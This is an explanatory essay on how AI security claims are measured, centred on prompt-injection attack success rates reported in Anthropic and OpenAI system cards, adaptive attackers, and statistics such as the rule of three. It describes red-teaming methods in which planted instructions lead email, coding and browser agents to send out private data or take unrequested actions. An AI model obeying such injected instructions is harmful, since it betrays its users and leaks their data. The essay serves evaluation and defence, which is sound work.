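# Measured security and safety indicators versus pass/fail claims for deployed AI systems

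## What a pass/fail claim says and what a measured indicator says

Companies describe the security and safety of the artificial intelligence (AI) systems they deploy mainly by stating that a system meets a standard or by publishing measurements, such as the share of attacks that succeeded in a test. Buyers, users and regulators rely on both. People in computer security, medicine and transport were debating the merits of each long before companies sold AI assistants.

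The main security problem for an assistant that reads a customer's email, summarises it and sends replies on request is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a message and the assistant obeys them instead of its user. Suppose the vendor first describes the product as "secure and certified", then replaces that phrase with three figures covering the past six months. Of 1,000 injection attempts by hired testers, 12 got the assistant to send data out, an attack success rate of 1.2%. Staff reviewed 20,000 randomly chosen sessions from live use and found four, or one in 5,000, in which the assistant did something nobody had asked for. There were two confirmed data leaks across 40,000 customer accounts.

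A buyer who reads that a product is "secure and certified" learns that an assessor found, on some date, that the product or the company's procedures met some list of requirements. These lists vary widely between certificates. The buyer cannot tell whether a rival with the same certificate is ten times safer, or whether last month's update made the product worse, because the wording would be the same either way.

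At the measured rate, a firm whose 500 employees each open 20 sessions a day should expect about two unrequested actions in its 10,000 daily sessions. That may be tolerable in an assistant that files newsletters but not in one that can pay invoices. The 1.2% is a chance per attempt, so to estimate the number of breaches, the buyer would also need to know how many attempts to expect and how skilled the attackers will be. The count of two leaks leaves out any that nobody noticed.

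A *pass/fail claim* states that a system does or does not meet a standard, without giving a measured quantity, such as "secure", "certified" or "below the threshold". A *posture indicator* is a measured quantity that describes how secure or safe a system is at a given time, such as an attack success rate or the time a company takes to patch a flaw. A vendor that measures 1.2%, compares it with a limit of 2% and announces only "below the threshold" has turned an indicator into a pass/fail claim and left out how far the result is from the limit. Vendors can have legitimate reasons to do this, since a purchase is a yes-or-no decision and a contract has to set a limit.

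### The developer's rate and the deployer's rate

The *developer* builds the model, and the *deployer* puts a system based on it into use. One company can be both, but the vendor of an email assistant often rents a model from a developer and adds its own instructions, tools and filters. Such a vendor may be tempted to quote the developer's published failure rate as its own.

An attack acts on the whole system. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat the target of an attack as the model together with its configuration, which includes the deployer's standing instructions and the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. The measured rate also depends on which attacks the testers tried and on who or what judged an attack successful. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, states that a harm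 rate is not a property of the model. Changing the attack procedure or the scoring rule changes the rate even when the model stays the same.

A public contest on this kind of product gives some evidence of how much the deployer's choices matter. In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) built a simulated email assistant and invited people to attack it; 839 participants made 461,640 attempts. To win, an attacker's email had to reach the model, evade any defences and trigger an unauthorised outgoing message with the right address and content. The organisers varied how many emails the assistant read at once and which defences it used, both of which a deployer decides. With one of the two models, attacks succeeded more often when the assistant had more text to read, and combining several defences cut success considerably. Models that had done well on older, fixed tests also failed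 far more often against the contest's attacks.

So a deployer's true rate may be higher or lower than the developer's figure, and only a test of the deployed system will show which. The same caution applies when a buyer compares two vendors' rates. Chouldechova and colleagues ask that the two numbers estimate comparable quantities and that each be a valid measurement of its quantity. Their analogy is a trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, a mismatch that a larger sample would not fix.

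### Why no observation shows a system to be secure

A vendor who calls a system "secure" is claiming that attackers will not get in. In *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, Herley (2016) found that a successful break shows a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure, because a system with no known break may just not have been attacked by someone able to break it yet.

A prediction with no deadline that something bad will happen can come true but can never be proven false. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but this doesn't refute the prediction that somebody will one day guess it. Observation therefore can never show that a system is secure. This also makes it impossible to refute the claim that some measure X is necessary for security, because a critic would have to show that a system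 without X is secure. New attacks keep providing reasons to require more measures, but no observation can justify dropping one.

The vendor's claim that "this product is secure" does a little better on this analysis because a single break refutes it, though it can never be confirmed.

Herley considers several ways around this problem. One is to define security as meeting a list of goals, which is roughly what a certificate does. An assessor can observe whether a product meets the goals, but an attacker who uses a method missing from the list still gets in. People who then extend the list concede that meeting it was never the real aim. Another is mathematical proof, but a proof holds only as far as its assumptions about what an attacker can do. Böhme (2024), in *Guarantees in Security*, observes that attackers keep finding flaws in provably secure systems.

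A third option is to drop "secure" and say that a measure "improves security". Herley shows that this claim is often neither modest nor testable. If people who adopt the measure fare no better than people who don't, its defenders can reply that lifeboats also make no difference to passengers until a ship sinks. They can also reply that the attack is rare. If it hits one user in a million each year, a fair test would have to follow millions of users for several years. Herley proposes stating in advance the conditions under which the measure should make a visible difference, so that everyone knows what would count against it.

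A posture indicator published with its conditions meets that demand because another tester can repeat the test and contradict the result. For example, a vendor might report that "under 2% of attempts by this procedure succeeded against this version in March". This is a much narrower claim than "secure". Using the March rate to predict how the system will fare next year requires an assumption about next year's attackers, and Herley's argument applies in full to a vendor who publishes 1.2% and lets the buyer read it as a forecast.

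### Whether security numbers predict anything

There is little evidence on how well such forecasts hold. Verendel (2009), in *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis*, surveyed much of the work published between 1981 and 2008 on quantifying security, and classified it by what the researchers quantified, what they assumed and how they checked their results. They had mostly not checked them against data from systems in operation. Many methods borrowed assumptions from fields such as economics and reliability theory, with little evidence that these hold for security. Verendel concluded that the validity of most methods was still unclear and that relying on them was itself risky.

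Anyone who hopes to replace certificates with numbers has to take Verendel's finding seriously, but it is a finding about missing evidence. A 2010 discussion on the security blog Shostack + Friends, *Is Quantified Security a Weak Hypothesis?*, stressed that Verendel had expressly declined to reject the idea of quantification. The blog's own objection was that "security" is too broad to test. Nobody would claim that a number can correctly represent "health" either, yet doctors measure many aspects of health and find the results useful.

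That objection seems right, and it helps distinguish among the email vendor's three figures. Data leaks and unrequested actions in live use are outcomes the buyer cares about directly. For the period measured, the vendor needs to show only that it looked hard enough to find them, not that they predict something else. The attack success rate comes from a test. A buyer who relies on it needs some reason to believe that products with lower test rates suffer fewer breaches, and Verendel could not find that kind of evidence.

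### Rates, denominators and intervals

A rate is a count of failures divided by a *denominator*, the number of attempts, conversations, miles or users among which the failures occurred. The choice of denominator can change what a figure means. Kaur gives an example from the document Anthropic published with Claude 2, an early model. Testers put 328 harmful prompts to the model, and it gave a response worse than a standard refusal on four of them, or 1.2% of prompts. But the testers had drawn five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the document did not give the number of bad responses. Readers therefore cannot calculate the rate per response, which matters most to users because responses are what they receive. Across nine such disclosures by leading developers, Kaur found only one result reported with both an exact count of harmful cases and an exact denominator.

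Even a well-defined rate is only an estimate. If the email vendor's testers ran another 1,000 attempts of the same kind, they might see 9 successes or 16. A *confidence interval* is the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the measured result. Over many uses, a method that produces 95% intervals will capture the true rate at least about 95% of the time. For 12 successes in 1,000 attempts, the interval runs from about 0.6% to 2.1%. For the same 1.2% rate measured over 10,000 attempts, it runs from about 1.0% to 1.4%. A buyer therefore can't conclude that a rival reporting 1.8% from 1,000 attempts is worse than the vendor with 12 successes, and can't judge how uncertain such a comparison is if a vendor publishes the percentage without the number of attempts.

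### When nothing has gone wrong: the rule of three

Vendors like to report zero failures, and zero is where intuition does worst. Let *p* be the true chance of failure on each trial. One trial passes without failure with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent trials all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The higher *p* is, the less likely a clean run becomes. The upper 95% limit is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

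(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. Hence *np* ≈ 3, and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the *rule of three*, a system with no failures in 100 trials could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3%. With no failures in 10,000 trials, the rate could be as high as about 0.03%. The firm that runs 10,000 sessions a day could therefore have up to about 300 failures a day in the first case and about three in the second.

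Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) introduced surgeons to the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, crediting a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. During the boom in keyhole surgery, surgeons were reporting series of operations with no deaths or no complications. Eypasch and colleagues calculated upper limits on the risk for published series in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured major blood vessel. Depending on the series, the true risk could have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or as high as 12 in 100.

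The limit is a worst case compatible with the data, not an estimate. Drug regulators ask for it when trials find no case of a suspected side effect, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that an effect nobody saw in the trials can therefore be listed as more frequent than it is. The rule also assumes that a failure would have been noticed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see a reported zero to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long.

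If an AI model safely handles every prompt in a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.57%. Kaur points out that this is real evidence about common failures, since a model that failed on 1% of such prompts would have only a 0.5% chance of a clean run. But a model that failed on one in 1,000 would have a clean run 59% of the time, so the result means little for rarer failures. Showing by testing that a system fails less than once in a billion hours would take three billion hours without a failure, or over 340,000 years on one machine. Butler and Finelli made this case at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* and concluded that statistical testing could not demonstrate such low failure rates.

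### An adversary who chooses the trials

The derivation multiplied (1 − *p*) by itself *n* times, which assumes that every trial has the same chance of failure and that trials are independent. Ordinary use fits these assumptions fairly well. Test prompts fit them less well because their writers tend to produce many variants of a few templates, and a model that refuses one variant will probably refuse the others. With ten variants per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 among them, Kaur's correction reduces 520 prompts to the equivalent of about 274 independent ones.

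An attacker breaks the assumption that inputs in use will resemble those in the test. If the email assistant fails on one phrasing in a million, a test of 10,000 random phrasings will almost certainly find no failures, and the resulting upper limit of 0.03% will be correct for random phrasings. But an attacker who finds the bad phrasing can send it to every customer, and it will work each time. A clean test bounds the failure rate only for inputs like those tested, not for inputs chosen because they cause failure.

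An *adaptive attacker* changes the attack in response to how the target behaves, so the number of probes overstates the number of independent trials. If an expert sends a hundred probes, each shaped by the reply to the last, Kaur counts one trial. A tester who claims a 3% upper limit from a hundred failed probes in one such campaign has made a serious mistake, because the exact upper limit with *n* = 1 is 95%. The 461,640 attempts in the email contest came from about 400 teams, who knew which defences they faced and got feedback on every submission. The number of independent trials for a confidence interval is probably much closer to 400.

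Skilled attack can still be a useful test. Kaur describes a hypothetical team that would break 90% of unsafe systems and only 10% of acceptable ones. If that team tries once and fails, the result is as strong a piece of evidence as clean results on about 4,400 fixed prompts aimed at a one-in-1,000 failure. To use this evidence, a buyer has to know how often the same team breaks a system known to be weak and one known to be sound. Developers often have a deliberately weakened model to test against, but according to Kaur, almost none publish how often their attackers break it.

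## Prompt injection success rates published by Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI publish how often prompt injection works on their models in *system cards*, the documents released with a model that report its safety tests and results. For Claude Opus 5, which came out in July 2026, Anthropic has published three success rates on the same 40 coding scenarios: 0.56%, 2.68% and 90.93%. The rates differ because Anthropic changed which parts of the system it included in the test between the first and the second, and used a better attacker for the third.

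### How a test is run

Each test scenario gives the model an ordinary job, such as fixing a bug or summarising an inbox, and includes material that an outsider could have written. It also sets a goal for the attacker, such as getting the model to send private files to an outside address. The attacker plants an instruction in that material, and the model either follows it or doesn't. In Anthropic's browser tests, a program in the test environment checks whether the attack worked, so nobody has to interpret the model's answer. Anthropic also picks browser scenarios in which the model always encounters the attack, although in real use many agents would never open the page that contains it.

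The attacker can be a person, a fixed list of attacks that worked on other models, or another AI system. In the coding scenarios in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, the attacker was Shade, an automated tool from the security company Gray Swan. Shade combines search, trial-and-error training and hints from human experts, and it gets 200 attempts at each scenario. Gray Swan trains it on the same 40 scenarios used in the test, but against earlier Claude models, so its training is not tailored to how Opus 5 responds.

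Testers also choose which safeguards to switch on. Anthropic's *probes* inspect what a tool returns, such as a web page or a file, before the model acts on it, and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction. *Auto mode*, a stronger setting in some Anthropic products, adds a second filter that blocks dangerous actions the model tries to take. Anthropic says it runs the probes in many of its own products. For a vendor that builds an email assistant on Claude, the rates without probes are the relevant ones unless the vendor has confirmed that its own system has them.

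### Rates per attempt and rates per scenario

Shade made 200 attempts against Opus 5 in each of 40 scenarios, with probes off and *thinking* on (a mode in which the model writes out its reasoning before acting). About 45 of the 8,000 attempts succeeded, an *attempt-level* rate of 0.56%. At least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios, a *scenario-level* rate of 32.5%.

The scenario-level rate is nearly 60 times the attempt-level rate, so a vendor and a critic could each quote a true number and seem to be discussing different products. The attempt-level rate describes the risk from an attacker who gets one try at each target. The scenario-level rate is closer to the risk a buyer faces from an attacker who can keep trying against one target without being noticed. It depends heavily on how many tries the tester allowed, because further attempts can only raise it. The result of 13 of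 40 scenarios is therefore hard to interpret without knowing that each scenario was attempted 200 times.

### Three rates for Claude Opus 5

| Card and attacker | Attempts, no probes | Scenarios, no probes | Attempts, with probes | Scenarios, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July, first version of Shade | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| September, same attacker, hand-offs counted | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
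| September, stronger attacker, hand-offs counted | 90.93% | 40 of 40 | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |

The second and third rows come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a larger model released on September 1. Anthropic runs filters for requests that might help someone with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. When a filter blocks a request, an older model can answer it instead; for cyber-related requests, that model is Claude Opus 4.8. The September tests were the first to count these hand-offs. Of the Opus 5 coding requests that got a valid response, 57% had gone to Opus 4.8.

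Opus 4.8 is much easier to attack than Opus 5. In July, Shade succeeded against it in 7.03% of attempts. If 57% of requests had that success rate and 43% had Opus 5's own rate of 0.56%, the combined rate would be a little over 4%, so the hand-offs are more than enough to explain the rise to 2.68%. Results for Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model, also support this explanation. None of its requests went to another model, and with thinking on, its attack success rate was about 0.3% in both cards, with 7 of 40 scenarios broken each time.

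The September rate is the better guide for a buyer because it includes requests handed off to another model, as happens when customers use the product. It also shows how a safeguard against one danger can increase another. With Fable 5.1, 95% of the coding requests went to Opus 4.8, and attacks succeeded on 9.77% of those. No attacks succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. If Anthropic had tested only the new model, its card could have reported no successful attacks, while customers would have faced an overall rate of 9.26%. Anthropic writes that it is working on how the filters interact.

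The September card also corrects a labelling error. Gray Swan found that runs labelled "without thinking" for the Claude 5 models had used thinking, because a change in the default settings switched it on unless the tester explicitly turned it off. In July, Anthropic reported that 0.41% of coding attempts succeeded against Opus 5 "without thinking". With the setting fixed and hand-offs counted, the rate is 3.61%. In tests where the model operates a computer through its screen, the rate rose from 0.39% to 3.57%. Hand-offs probably explain little of that second increase, since the rate with thinking on fell from 0.54% to 0.18% over the same period. A deployer who had turned thinking off and relied on the July card would have been using rates measured with thinking on.

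The 90.93% comes from running a new version of Shade, which Gray Swan trained for longer and on more varied attacks, on the same 40 scenarios. It succeeded against Opus 5 at least once in every scenario, with or without probes, although the probes cut its attempt-level rate to about a fifth. Anthropic calls this a highly permissive threat model because real attackers usually don't know the target's exact setup, and each failed attempt makes them more likely to be noticed. That is reasonable, and the 90.93% does not predict how many customers will suffer a breach. But anyone can subscribe to a popular coding assistant and practise on it privately before attacking someone else's. Anthropic plans to use the stronger attacker as its main coding test from now on.

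Changing the attacker also reversed the two models' ranking. Without probes, the first version of Shade had a success rate of 2.68% against Opus 5 and 9.26% against Fable 5.1. The stronger version's rates were 90.93% against Opus 5 and 56.87% against Fable 5.1. Turning the probes on lowers all four rates but does not undo the reversal. A buyer who chose between the models using only one of these tests would be assuming that future attackers will resemble that version of Shade.

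### OpenAI's rates for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI distinguishes two kinds of attack. In a *direct* attack, the user types instructions meant to override the rules set by OpenAI or the deployer. In an *indirect* attack, the instructions are in third-party content, as in the email assistant's case, where the user is the victim. OpenAI now tests for both kinds mainly with GPT-Red, a model it trained to write attacks.

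Published rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, vary almost as widely as those for Opus 5. NeuralTrust, which sells AI security products, reported from the model's June card that Sol scored a perfect 1.000 on attacks through *connectors*, which link the model to services such as a user's email, and 0.910 on *function-calling*, in which the model operates other software. On August 3 OpenAI added results from GPT-Red. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks but 3.77% of indirect ones, about 75 times the direct rate. A buyer of an email assistant who saw only the direct figure, or only the perfect connector score, would think the risk much lower than the indirect figure suggests.

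OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on September 3, 2026, reports how often the model successfully defended against prompt injection, averaged over queries. On indirect attacks, this rate rose from 96.23% for Sol, the previous flagship, to 99.79% for Astra. The attackers' success rate therefore fell eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. On direct attacks, Astra's defense rate was 99.99%. OpenAI reports these averages without the number of queries behind them, so readers can't calculate confidence intervals.

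### A shared test from Gray Swan

Both companies also report results on one outside *benchmark*, a fixed test for comparing models. Gray Swan runs the benchmark, which grew out of public contests where people tried to get AI agents to leak data, delete files or move money. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe an early contest. Their co-authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government AI testing institutes, so the developers being compared helped to make the test.

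For the version of the test in Anthropic's July card, Gray Swan kept 1,130 attacks that had worked across several models and ran them in 28 scenarios. A single attempt succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.1% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time. For Opus 5, the rates were 0.2% and 2.0%. Gray Swan later added newer attacks, and the results for previously tested models changed.

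| Model | July card: 1 attempt | July card: 15 attempts | September cards: 1 attempt | September cards: 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | not given | 27.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | not yet released | not yet released | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | not yet released | not yet released | not given | 8.5% |

The attack success rate rose from 20.0% to 27.0% for Sol and from 2.0% to 4.8% for Opus 5. Part of the change for Opus 5 may come from counting hand-offs, although with Fable 5.1 on this benchmark the older model was no easier to attack than the new one. Scores from a benchmark that is updated over time need the date of the attack set, because a vendor that compares its September score with a rival's July score is comparing results from two different tests.

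The September figures for Fable 5.1 and Astra are based on nearly the same attacks (1,804 and 1,810), but the tested systems were set up differently. Anthropic left out its probes, which protect specifically against injection, and kept its ordinary filters. OpenAI says only that Astra had safeguards enabled. Because Anthropic tested without its injection-specific protections, the setup gives no obvious reason to discount Claude's lead. Anthropic also notes that a model targeted in the contests tends to score worse because people tailored attacks to it, so in September it reported only models that had not been targets.

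Attack success rates also vary by kind of work, which an average doesn't show. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 4.1% of cases when it operated a computer through the screen, in 0.3% when it wrote code and in none when it used tools. For anyone deploying a screen-operating agent, the 4.1% is therefore the relevant starting point rather than the overall 1.0%.

The three GPT-5.6 models are a second case in which the ranking reverses between tests. On OpenAI's own indirect prompt injection test, the flagship Sol did slightly worse than the two cheaper models, with attacks succeeding 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. On Gray Swan's July benchmark, Sol did best, with a success rate within 15 attempts of 20.0%, compared with 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. Gray Swan's ranking is more persuasive because the gaps between models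 are much larger and, as far as either company reports, none of the models had been trained against Gray Swan's attacks.

### From one attempt to fifteen

When a company publishes only a one-attempt rate, a buyer might try to work out the risk from repeated attempts. If *p* is the chance that one attempt succeeds, *k* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, as in the derivation of the rule of three. The chance of at least one success is therefore

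1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

For Sol, with *p* = 0.031 and *k* = 15, the formula gives 1 − 0.969¹⁵, or about 37.6%, but Gray Swan measured 20.0%. The formula also overestimates in other cases, including Claude Opus 4.5, an older model whose rates over longer runs appear in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
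|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |

The published *p* is an average over scenarios that differ greatly in difficulty. Imagine ten scenarios. In one of them attacks work half the time, and in the other nine they never work. The average rate is 5%, and the formula gives a 54% chance of a success within 15 attempts. But if an attacker picks one of the ten scenarios at random and tries it 15 times, the true chance is just under 10%, because nine times out of ten the attacker has picked a scenario that can't be broken. More attempts help a lot in a weak scenario and hardly at all in a strong one. For any mixture of easy and hard scenarios, the formula applied to the average rate comes out too high. (In mathematical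 terms, (1 − *p*)ᵏ is a convex function of *p*, so its average over scenarios is at least as large as its value at the average *p*.)

The coding results for Opus 5 show the same pattern on a larger scale. If every attempt had a 0.56% chance of success in every scenario, 200 attempts on each would have broken about 27 of the 40 scenarios. Shade broke 13, so the weakness was concentrated in a minority of them. This is useful to developers, who may be able to find out what those 13 had in common.

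The formula is correct for an attacker who makes one attempt on each of 15 unrelated targets, drawn at random from scenarios like those in the test. Each attempt then has the average chance of success, and if the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 37.6% for Sol. The 15-attempt rate in the cards describes an attacker who needs to compromise a particular target, which is less likely to succeed. Neither calculation accounts for an attacker who learns from failed attempts. Gray Swan's benchmark replays fixed attacks, but a person who sees why one attempt failed may have a better chance on the next, so the formula can underestimate that person's chance of success.

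### No successes in 129 browser scenarios

Anthropic's July card includes a test for which professional testers wrote attacks for 129 scenarios where the model uses a web browser, with ten attempts at each. No attack succeeded against Opus 5 with auto mode on.

By the rule of three, the true share of scenarios that an attacker could break in ten attempts might still be as high as 3/129, or about 2.3%. The number of scenarios is a safer denominator than the number of attempts. Dividing by all 1,290 attempts would give a limit of 0.23%, but it would wrongly treat ten attempts on the same scenario as independent trials. With safeguards off, 3.70% of attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, and these roughly 48 successes all occurred in just 11 scenarios.

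A limit of 2.3% is still a good result, especially since Opus 4.8 without safeguards had failed in 81 of the same 129 scenarios. It is less clear how well the result applies to new attacks. In July, Anthropic called the browser test "adaptive". In September, it used 110 scenarios, no longer called the test adaptive, and explained that testers had developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 before Anthropic applied them to newer models. If testers developed the July attacks in the same way, the zero shows that attacks designed for an older model fail against Opus 5 in auto mode. Testers targeting Opus 5 itself might have found attacks that succeed.

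In September, Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5.1 had no failures in the 110 scenarios with auto mode on. Fable 5, the previous version of Fable, had one, on a request that had gone to Opus 4.8. In July, one attack also got past auto mode in a test of Opus 4.8. Anthropic checked the September failures by hand and rated the scenarios low in severity, but the failures show that attacks can get through both filters.

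### Adaptive attackers

Anthropic warns in both cards that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security, and cites *The attacker moves second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025). Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts a user writes to get a model to give harmful help it should refuse). The papers proposing most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. When attackers adapted to each defence, using automated search, reinforcement learning and human testers, their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

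Later evidence on jailbreaks fits this pattern. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested two Claude models with four families of automated attack, covering 7,826 harmful requests. Almost all attacks that disguised the request in a fixed way failed, and most successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's answers. Jailbreaks differ from prompt injection because the user is the attacker, but a low success rate for fixed attacks seems to be similarly weak evidence of security in both.

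By this standard, much of what Anthropic published about Opus 5 in July is weaker than it first appears. Shade had been developed against earlier models, and the attacks in Gray Swan's benchmark came from contests with other targets. Anthropic's earlier cards had also reported on a live contest in which people attacked its newest model directly, but the contest for Opus 5 was still being set up in July. The 90.93% figure less than six weeks later is what one would expect if the July model had seemed strong partly because the attacker was out of date.

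### Training against the attacker that does the scoring

According to OpenAI's account of how it built GPT-Red, it trained GPT-5.6 on attacks GPT-Red produced, and GPT-5.6 became highly resistant to GPT-Red. OpenAI then used GPT-Red to measure GPT-5.6, and continued the approach with Astra. OpenAI's headline figures therefore can't show how much of the improvement from 3.77% to 0.21% may be a general ability to ignore injected instructions and how much may be familiarity with GPT-Red's attacks.

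Two results suggest that a good part of the improvement is general. First, GPT-Red is a capable attacker outside its training. In OpenAI's rerun of the contest that Dziemian and colleagues described, it succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers, IT Brief UK reported. Second, on Gray Swan's test, where OpenAI did not write the attacks, the 15-attempt rate fell from 27.0% for Sol to 8.5% for Astra. This is a large, roughly threefold improvement, but the improvement on OpenAI's own test was eighteenfold. The two tests use different kinds of measures, so the ratios are only roughly comparable. An 8.5% chance of a break within 15 attempts is still high enough to concern a deployer.

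In OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests for Astra, half of the prompts came from an attacker that was not used to produce training data. If a model does well against the attacker used in training and poorly against the held-out one, the gap shows how much of its score comes from familiarity with the first attacker. OpenAI describes no such split for its prompt injection scores, and publishing one would make the 99.79% figure much more informative.

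In Anthropic's coding test, the attacker trained on the same scenarios used for scoring, so its success rate is probably higher than that of an attacker that hadn't seen them. Readers can treat this rate as a deliberately pessimistic estimate. A rate measured with an attacker that helped train the model is more likely to understate the risk.

### Retired tests

A test is *saturated* when current systems score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish between them. Both companies have dropped tests for this reason. Anthropic stopped reporting Agent Red Teaming, an older Gray Swan benchmark, because Claude models had been at or near the top for several releases. OpenAI dropped its tests for connectors and for search and function-calling. It also said, as quoted by The Hacker News (2026), that GPT-5.6 had saturated several of its tests of indirect injection in developer tools and browsing,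 with accuracy above 97%.

Developers have good reason to drop a test that no longer distinguishes between models, but readers can easily mistake "saturated" for a description of the risk rather than the test. An accuracy of 97% means that 3% of attacks still succeed. On Gray Swan's benchmark, a single attack on Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 20.0%. If NeuralTrust's figure is right, Sol was also still failing 9% of the time on function-calling when its June card came out. OpenAI dropped the test that September and gave no final score for Astra in its discussion of prompt injection, so outsiders can't see how far that weakness had shrunk.

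A saturated test would also be the quickest way to notice that an update had reopened a vulnerability the company had already fixed. A company could keep running its retired tests and publish a one-line result for each, which would take little effort and let customers compare results from model to model.

### What each company discloses

Anthropic discloses more than OpenAI. For coding, screen-operating and browser agents, it reports success rates by attempt and by scenario, states how many attempts the attacker had, and shows results with and without safeguards. Readers can use these details to recover the counts and judge whether a difference is real. In the September screen-operating test, for example, attackers succeeded twice in 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 and five times against Opus 5, a difference Anthropic treats as noise. Anthropic also published the labelling error and the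 90.93% figure, which outsiders could not easily have discovered.

OpenAI gives averages for direct and indirect attacks, along with the outside benchmark. The Astra card also has a dated log of corrections and later additions, which makes it easier to see what changed after publication. For one class of attack that imitates the model's own reasoning, however, OpenAI reported only that the success rate had fallen from over 95% against GPT-5.1 to below 10% against Sol. "Below 10%" is a threshold claim that could mean 9% or almost zero.

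All these figures also go out of date quickly. Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on November 9, ten weeks after the card for Fable 5.1. The new model's card again has a section on prompt injection, which *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists among the parts under review. Buyers need the rates for the version they use, and a contract that quotes a rate should name the version, the attacker and the safeguards.

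### How the press reported the numbers

When companies publish more results, journalists have more numbers to choose from, and the worst ones make the strongest headlines. After Anthropic published the results for Opus 4.5, The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the model had beaten its rivals, some of which attackers had broken as much as 92% of the time. But it wrote in its headline that the model "still falls to strong attacks alarmingly often".

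The July card reported that browser attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards. No customer had that setup, so the figure doesn't measure how often attacks succeeded against customers. Anthropic ran the test in its product Claude Cowork, which always has probes on for customers, and switched them off only to study the model by itself. With auto mode on, one attempt in 1,290 succeeded.

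The Decoder reported Opus 5's result, no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios, as a possible solution to browser-based prompt injection, although the same article mentioned OpenAI's admission that the problem may never be fully solved. The result is compatible with a failure rate of 2.3%, so it can't support describing the model as a possible solution. Less than six weeks later, Anthropic reported that the stronger version of Shade had succeeded against the same model in all 40 coding scenarios.

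A few headlines are weak evidence about the press as a whole, but they suggest an awkward incentive for companies deciding what to publish, because Anthropic got better coverage for a zero on a test with old attacks than for a non-zero rate that was better than its competitors'. The simplest way to reduce that incentive would be for competitors to publish the same figures, so that a reporter who finds 31.5% in one card can look up the equivalent in the others.

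## Failure rates in live use

Gray Swan's attacks and Anthropic's browser scenarios measure how a system handles inputs designed to break it. A hospital that buys software to summarise patients' records also needs to know how often the software makes serious errors in ordinary use. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose product drafts clinical notes and summaries, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. A hallucination here means an incorrect or misleading output.

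At least four major Texas hospitals were sending Pieces their patients' data in real time. The Texas Attorney General investigated and alleged that the company's metrics were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived the hospitals. The attorney general announced a settlement in 2024, so no court ruled on the allegations. The settlement requires Pieces to clearly disclose what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. It lasts five years, though the attorney general can end it after one. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes its rate is accurate.

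The requirement to define the metrics addresses a real gap. Healthcare Dive reported that Pieces had advertised rates below 0.001% for "critical" hallucinations and below 1 in 100,000 for "severe" ones. These thresholds are the same, so a buyer can't tell from them alone how a critical error differs from a severe one. Buyers equally need to know the denominator. If a summary contains 50 statements, one severe error per 100,000 statements means one in every 2,000 summaries.

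### What it takes to support 1 in 100,000

By the rule of three, a company that wants to claim a severe-error rate below 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence needs to review about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. If reviewers find one, it needs about 474,000. At five minutes per summary, reading 300,000 would take 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work for one clinician.

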